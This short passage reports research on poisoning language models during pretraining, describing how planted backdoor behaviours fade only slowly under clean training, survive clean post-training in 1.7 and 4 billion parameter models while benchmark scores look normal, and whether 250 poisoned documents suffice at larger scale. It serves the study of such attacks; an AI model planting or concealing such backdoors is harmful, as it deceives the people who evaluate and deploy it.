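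In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, later training on clean text weakened the planted behaviour only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the malicious documents had been distributed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some behaviours planted in pretraining survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and that these models scored normally on standard benchmarks. Neither study tested a model as large as today's leading ones, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.
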